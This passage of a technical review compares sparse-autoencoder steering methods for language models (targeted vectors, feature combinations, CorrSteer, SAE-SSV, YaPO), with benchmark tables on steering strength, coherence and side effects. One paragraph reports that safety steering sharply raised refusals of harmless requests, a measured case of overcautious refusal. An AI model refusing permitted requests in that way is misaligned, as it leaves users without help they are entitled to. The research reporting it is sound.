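| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 |
| French | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.319 |
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Love | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.423 |
| Praise | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.284 |
| Wanting to die | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.187 |
| Weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Average | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |

The targeted vectors win on seven topics and roughly tie on conspiracy. Raw features beat mean-difference vectors only on praise and weddings. London and weddings together account for about two thirds of the targeted vectors' lead over mean-difference vectors, but even without London, the targeted vectors would average 0.338 and the mean-difference vectors 0.238.

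For weddings, we can roughly estimate the targeted vector's coherence score from 0.543, the product of its behaviour and coherence scores. The behaviour score never rose much above 0.75, so the coherence score must have been at least about 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the unsteered model. By this measure, the targeted vector produced a strong effect and made the text more coherent.

That gain in coherence may be an artefact. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with the correction term alone, −Mb, coherence rose to 0.72, while random vectors did not raise it. At a strength of 100, almost every text contained a proper noun. The model wrote about a music video, a film based on a memoir, and growing up in Atlanta. The researchers suspect that the judge may give higher coherence scores to text with names in it. If so, the correction has a side effect of its own, which raises the coherence score.

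The score also doesn't reflect a loss of variety, because the judge rates each of the 256 texts separately. At a strength of 100, the best for London, the texts mentioned the National Portrait Gallery, a family home in north London and the *Sherlock* series. Above 160, nearly all of them were about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

A text of only 32 tokens also has little room to become repetitive or incoherent. The researchers used a base model, so they couldn't test whether it still followed instructions, and they didn't test its knowledge or mathematics. They repeated the test with the opening "Surprisingly," and got similar results.

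Targeted vectors had a smaller advantage on Gemma-2-9B, where they averaged 0.338, compared with 0.253 for mean-difference vectors and 0.218 for raw features. Mean-difference vectors beat targeted vectors on four of the nine topics and roughly tied with them on anger. Raw features improved the most over their scores on the smaller model, and beat mean-difference vectors on five topics.

### Choosing several features as the target

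A targeted vector needs a feature to aim at, and in the original method a person picks it. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, choose the target from examples instead. They encode short texts with and without the behaviour, such as "You're my everything" and "You mean nothing to me" for love, and subtract the average feature activations of the second set from those of the first. They then filter the differences in three steps:

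1. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens.
2. Remove features that are most active on the marker at the beginning of a text.
3. Keep the features with the largest remaining differences.

The result is a list t with one entry per feature, most of them zero. The steering vector is

s = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

using the map that Chalnev and colleagues had already fitted. If t contains a single feature, this is the same as SAE-Targeted Steering.

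The third step could also keep features that are more active on the unwanted texts and steer away from them. This usually made steering worse, so Soo and colleagues dropped it. For praise, the suppressed features included humour and sarcasm, crime, possessive pronouns and fatigue. A text can differ from praise in many ways, and suppressing them all removes necessary language. Conmy and Nanda's wedding vector did need its negative features, but it came from two nearly identical sentences.

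On the same nine topics, the average scores were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Targeted vector, one feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Targeted vector, several features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Using several features gave the best score on eight topics with the smaller model, but on only four with the larger one. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Soo and colleagues tried one to eight features for each topic and kept the number that scored best with the same prompt and scoring method as the final test. They did no comparable search for the one-feature version.

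Soo and colleagues also tested how steering affected unrelated abilities in Gemma-2-2B. They measured perplexity on 100 web documents and accuracy on small samples of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options. At strengths below 50, every method scored close to the unsteered model on both benchmarks. Between 50 and 150, accuracy fell steeply to near zero for all of them. The methods differed most clearly at strengths below 40, where raw features raised perplexity more than the others did.

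These results are less reassuring for targeted vectors than they look, because a vector that scores well for behaviour and coherence may well have considerably reduced the model's knowledge. The best strength on this model was 80 for the several-feature love vector and 100 for the one-feature London vector, both within the range where benchmark accuracy was falling steeply. However, the benchmark tests used vectors for anger, Christianity and conspiracy, so the love and London vectors might have done less harm.

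However, these tests compare the methods using vectors of equal length, and targeted vectors might do less damage when the effects are equal. Soo and colleagues measured both effect and damage but didn't plot one against the other.

### How far can the map be trusted?

The term b has entries of −0.97 and 0.85 for two features that respond strongly to the marker at the beginning of a text. It would be zero if effects were proportional to the steering vector, because adding nothing changes nothing. For comparison, steering with the wedding feature raised the feature for marriage by 0.74. So some changes occur whatever the steering direction, and reversing a vector wouldn't reverse them. The map also describes only one level of disturbance, a rise of 0.5 in the loss, while users may need to steer more weakly or more strongly.

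A single matrix also has to serve for every context. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* sets out the approximation behind such a map. If φⱼ(h) is the activation of a later feature j when the residual stream is h, then a small push α along direction d changes it by about

α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) depends on h, so it varies with the text, and the matrix M averages over this variation. At the same layer, Hoang and colleagues found that effects rarely keep the same direction across contexts, though they measured logits after removing a feature, not text after adding one. A map fitted to continuations of short, neutral openings could be right on average but wrong for coding or medical questions.

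Chalnev and colleagues judge the map by how well its vectors steer, and give no figure for how accurately it predicts the effects of new vectors. Duan's study gives some reason to doubt that such predictions are accurate on Gemma-2-2B. Its predictors ranked features by how many later features each would change, and the correlation with the measured ranking was only 0.381 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.631 on Llama-3.1-8B.

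The map can also miss effects that its SAE can't represent or that don't appear in the sampled texts. If steering makes the model worse at arithmetic, short texts beginning "I think" probably won't show it, and the SAE may have no feature for it anyway. A vector could therefore cause serious side effects that the map doesn't predict. Chalnev and colleagues had a language model judge the final texts, which avoided the circularity of scoring them with the SAE.

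Finally, the method can only target concepts that the SAE has learned. The SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model had no feature active only on London, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The targeted vector scored 0.314 on this model, compared with 0.538 on the smaller one.

They partly solve this by finding the rotation that best maps decoder directions to the corresponding columns of M. Applying it to a feature from any other SAE at the same layer gives a steering vector without new measurements. With the correction for average effects, rotated vectors averaged 0.312 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.129 for raw features. They beat the targeted vectors on anger, conspiracy, French and wanting to die, but scored only 0.087 on Christianity. Since one fixed rotation, together with the correction, raised the average this much, the direction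 that represents a concept and the direction that produces it seem to differ in a fairly regular way.

Moving to another layer requires a new map. Soo and colleagues worked only at layer 12 because gathering the data takes a long time and nobody had published maps for other layers of the two models.

### Combining features with the help of examples

Other methods use labelled examples instead of the map to decide how much of each feature to add. The resulting residual-stream vector combines many decoder directions and is as dense as a mean-difference vector, with the SAE only restricting which directions can be combined.

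Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, keep features that are both stronger and more often active on safe answers than on unsafe ones, and add up their decoder directions. They tested whether this made models resist harmful requests and avoid toxic text, and scaled the vector to the same length as a mean-difference vector. Their comparison also includes a feature-steering baseline adapted from AxBench. "Safety" here is the average of two defence rates:

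| Model and method | Safety | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B base, unsteered | 59.97% | 62.34% | 67.55% |
| Mean-difference vector | 79.88% | 61.35% | 68.54% |
| AxBench feature steering | 80.98% | 62.60% | 69.07% |
| Combined features | 83.45% | 62.35% | 65.05% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct, unsteered | 83.89% | 72.06% | 75.66% |
| Mean-difference vector | 95.12% | 70.77% | 75.21% |
| AxBench feature steering | 94.58% | 70.89% | 72.63% |
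| Combined features | 97.56% | 70.27% | 71.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 59.08% | 58.10% | 43.97% |
| Mean-difference vector | 70.74% | 57.64% | 44.35% |
| AxBench feature steering | 71.36% | 57.88% | 43.44% |
| Combined features | 72.23% | 58.29% | 39.35% |

Combining features had the strongest effect on all three models, but it also harmed mathematics the most. Its GSM8K scores are 3.5 to 5 points lower than the mean-difference vector's, while its safety scores are 1.5 to 3.6 points higher. The trade-off is especially poor on Llama. A possible cause is the SAE's decoder bias, a constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Wang and colleagues include it in their steering vector, although it has nothing to do with safety.

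The middle rows of each group are closer to a comparison at equal effect than most published results. On all three models, feature steering and mean-difference vectors differ by at most 1.1 points on safety. Feature steering scores 0.1 to 1.3 points higher on MMLU for each model. On GSM8K, it scores half a point higher on one model and 0.9 and 2.6 points lower on the other two. At this fairly mild level of damage, neither method clearly has fewer side effects.

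*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports a later test of the combined-feature method. For sentiment on Llama-2-7B, the method succeeded about as often as the mean-difference vector (45%), but its text was less fluent (4.21 against 4.37). On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded more often (50.0% against 42.5%) with almost identical fluency (4.51 and 4.52).

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, use outcomes instead of paired texts. While the model answers training questions, they record feature activations and compute each feature's correlation with a correct answer. They then add the most strongly correlated feature from every layer, at its average activation on correct answers. A second version keeps only the features that improve accuracy when tested individually. To measure side effects they use

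side-effect ratio = (answers changed from right to wrong) / (all answers whose correctness changed)

| Task | One feature per layer | Tested features only | Mean-difference, adapted | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.62 | – |

The ratio counts mistakes only on the task that the steering is supposed to improve, so it doesn't measure damage to other abilities. It can also fall because the steering corrects more answers, even if it causes just as many mistakes. On MMLU, the features turned 182 right answers wrong and the mean-difference method 186, so their ratios differ mainly because the features corrected 697 answers and the other method 515. The mean-difference baseline is also a weak substitute for an ordinary dense vector, because Cho and colleagues adapted it to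 their own pipeline. They attribute its poor ratios to the fact that it was designed for dense activations instead of SAE features.

Their refusal test is more informative about side effects. At the default strength, Gemma-2-2B refused 60.4% of harmful requests, up from 46.4%, and MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 21.9%, a larger increase than for harmful ones. At twice that strength, the model collapsed and refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, though its MMLU accuracy was still 49.9%, compared with 52.2% without steering.

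### Training a vector inside the sparse space

Gradient descent can also set the strengths of the features. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, first find 128 features that separate two kinds of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. They train 50 classifiers on these features, average the classifiers' weights and keep the smallest set of features that separates the texts best. Only these features may have non-zero entries in the steering vector v. If z is the list of feature activations for a text of the unwanted kind and z′ = z + v, training minimises

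‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² + L + β Σ|vᵢ|

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for the wanted and unwanted texts (the experiments also weight the terms). The first two terms move the text's features towards the wanted average and away from the other. L is a language-modelling loss, which rises when the model's text gets worse, and the last term favours using few features.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were better than those of mean-difference vectors in every respect that He and colleagues measured. The last two columns show changes from unsteered text in the range of vocabulary and in entropy, so negative values mean more repetitive text:

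| Target and method | Success | Vocabulary | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, mean-difference | 45.6% | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Positive sentiment, sparse | 63.2% | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Right-leaning politics, mean-difference | 43.7% | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| Right-leaning politics, sparse | 60.5% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| False statements, mean-difference | 28.7% | −0.72 | −1.10 |
| False statements, sparse | 34.1% | −0.31 | −0.24 |

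The sparse vector has more effect and does less damage, so the methods don't need to be compared at equal effect. The pattern was the same in both Gemma 2 models. It is unclear whether the sparse space explains the advantage, because the mean-difference vector was not trained on the model's output.

The study's ablation suggests that training matters more than restricting the vector to relevant features. For positive sentiment, the unsteered model succeeded 12.3% of the time and produced disordered text 8.5% of the time. An untrained vector restricted to the same features raised success only to 13.7%. Training without the language-modelling loss raised it to 28.6%, but 43.3% of the outputs were disordered. Training with that loss raised success to 63.2%, with 13.3% of outputs disordered. Restricting the features evidently didn't protect the text by itself, and a dense vector trained with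 the same loss might have benefited just as much.

Some of the selected features also had labels that seemed irrelevant. The ten with the largest weights for sentiment included one for legal injunctions and one for punctuation. The low rate of damage didn't carry over to new material. Steering increased disordered outputs from 16.7% to 28.7% on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and from 9.8% to 41.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

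*YaPO* supplies the missing comparison, because it trains a sparse and a dense vector with nearly the same objective. Both learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The dense version adds its vector directly to the activation. The sparse version adds v to the feature activations, sets any negative results to zero, decodes, and restores the reconstruction error. At each token this changes the activation by

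Σ (max(0, zᵢ + vᵢ) − zᵢ) dᵢ

If vᵢ is negative, the edit to feature i does nothing on tokens where that feature is inactive. The change made by the sparse version therefore depends partly on which features are active, whereas a constant dense vector makes the same change at every token. Otherwise, the sparse version is hardly restricted. The objective has no penalty to keep v sparse, and an SAE has many more decoder directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can probably produce almost any direction.

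The sparse version learned much faster. Its loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while the dense version's was still above 0.3 after 600. The study attributes this to cleaner features, but v also has many more adjustable numbers than a dense vector does. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that sometimes named the user's country and sometimes left it to be inferred. The open-ended answers have scores from 0 to 10:

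| Measure | Unsteered | Mean-difference | Dense, trained | Sparse, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 24.1% | 41.0% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Portuguese, open-ended | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, multiple choice | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Arabic, open-ended | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| MMLU with the Arabic vectors | 57.58% | 57.14% | 57.62% | 57.10% |

The sparse vector has the larger effect on multiple-choice questions in both languages, while the open-ended results are mixed. On MMLU, the trained dense vector leaves accuracy unchanged, while the sparse one lowers it by about half a point, about as much as the mean-difference vector does. The mean-difference vector does more damage to open-ended answers, where it more than halves the Portuguese score. Training prevented that damage in both the dense and sparse vectors.
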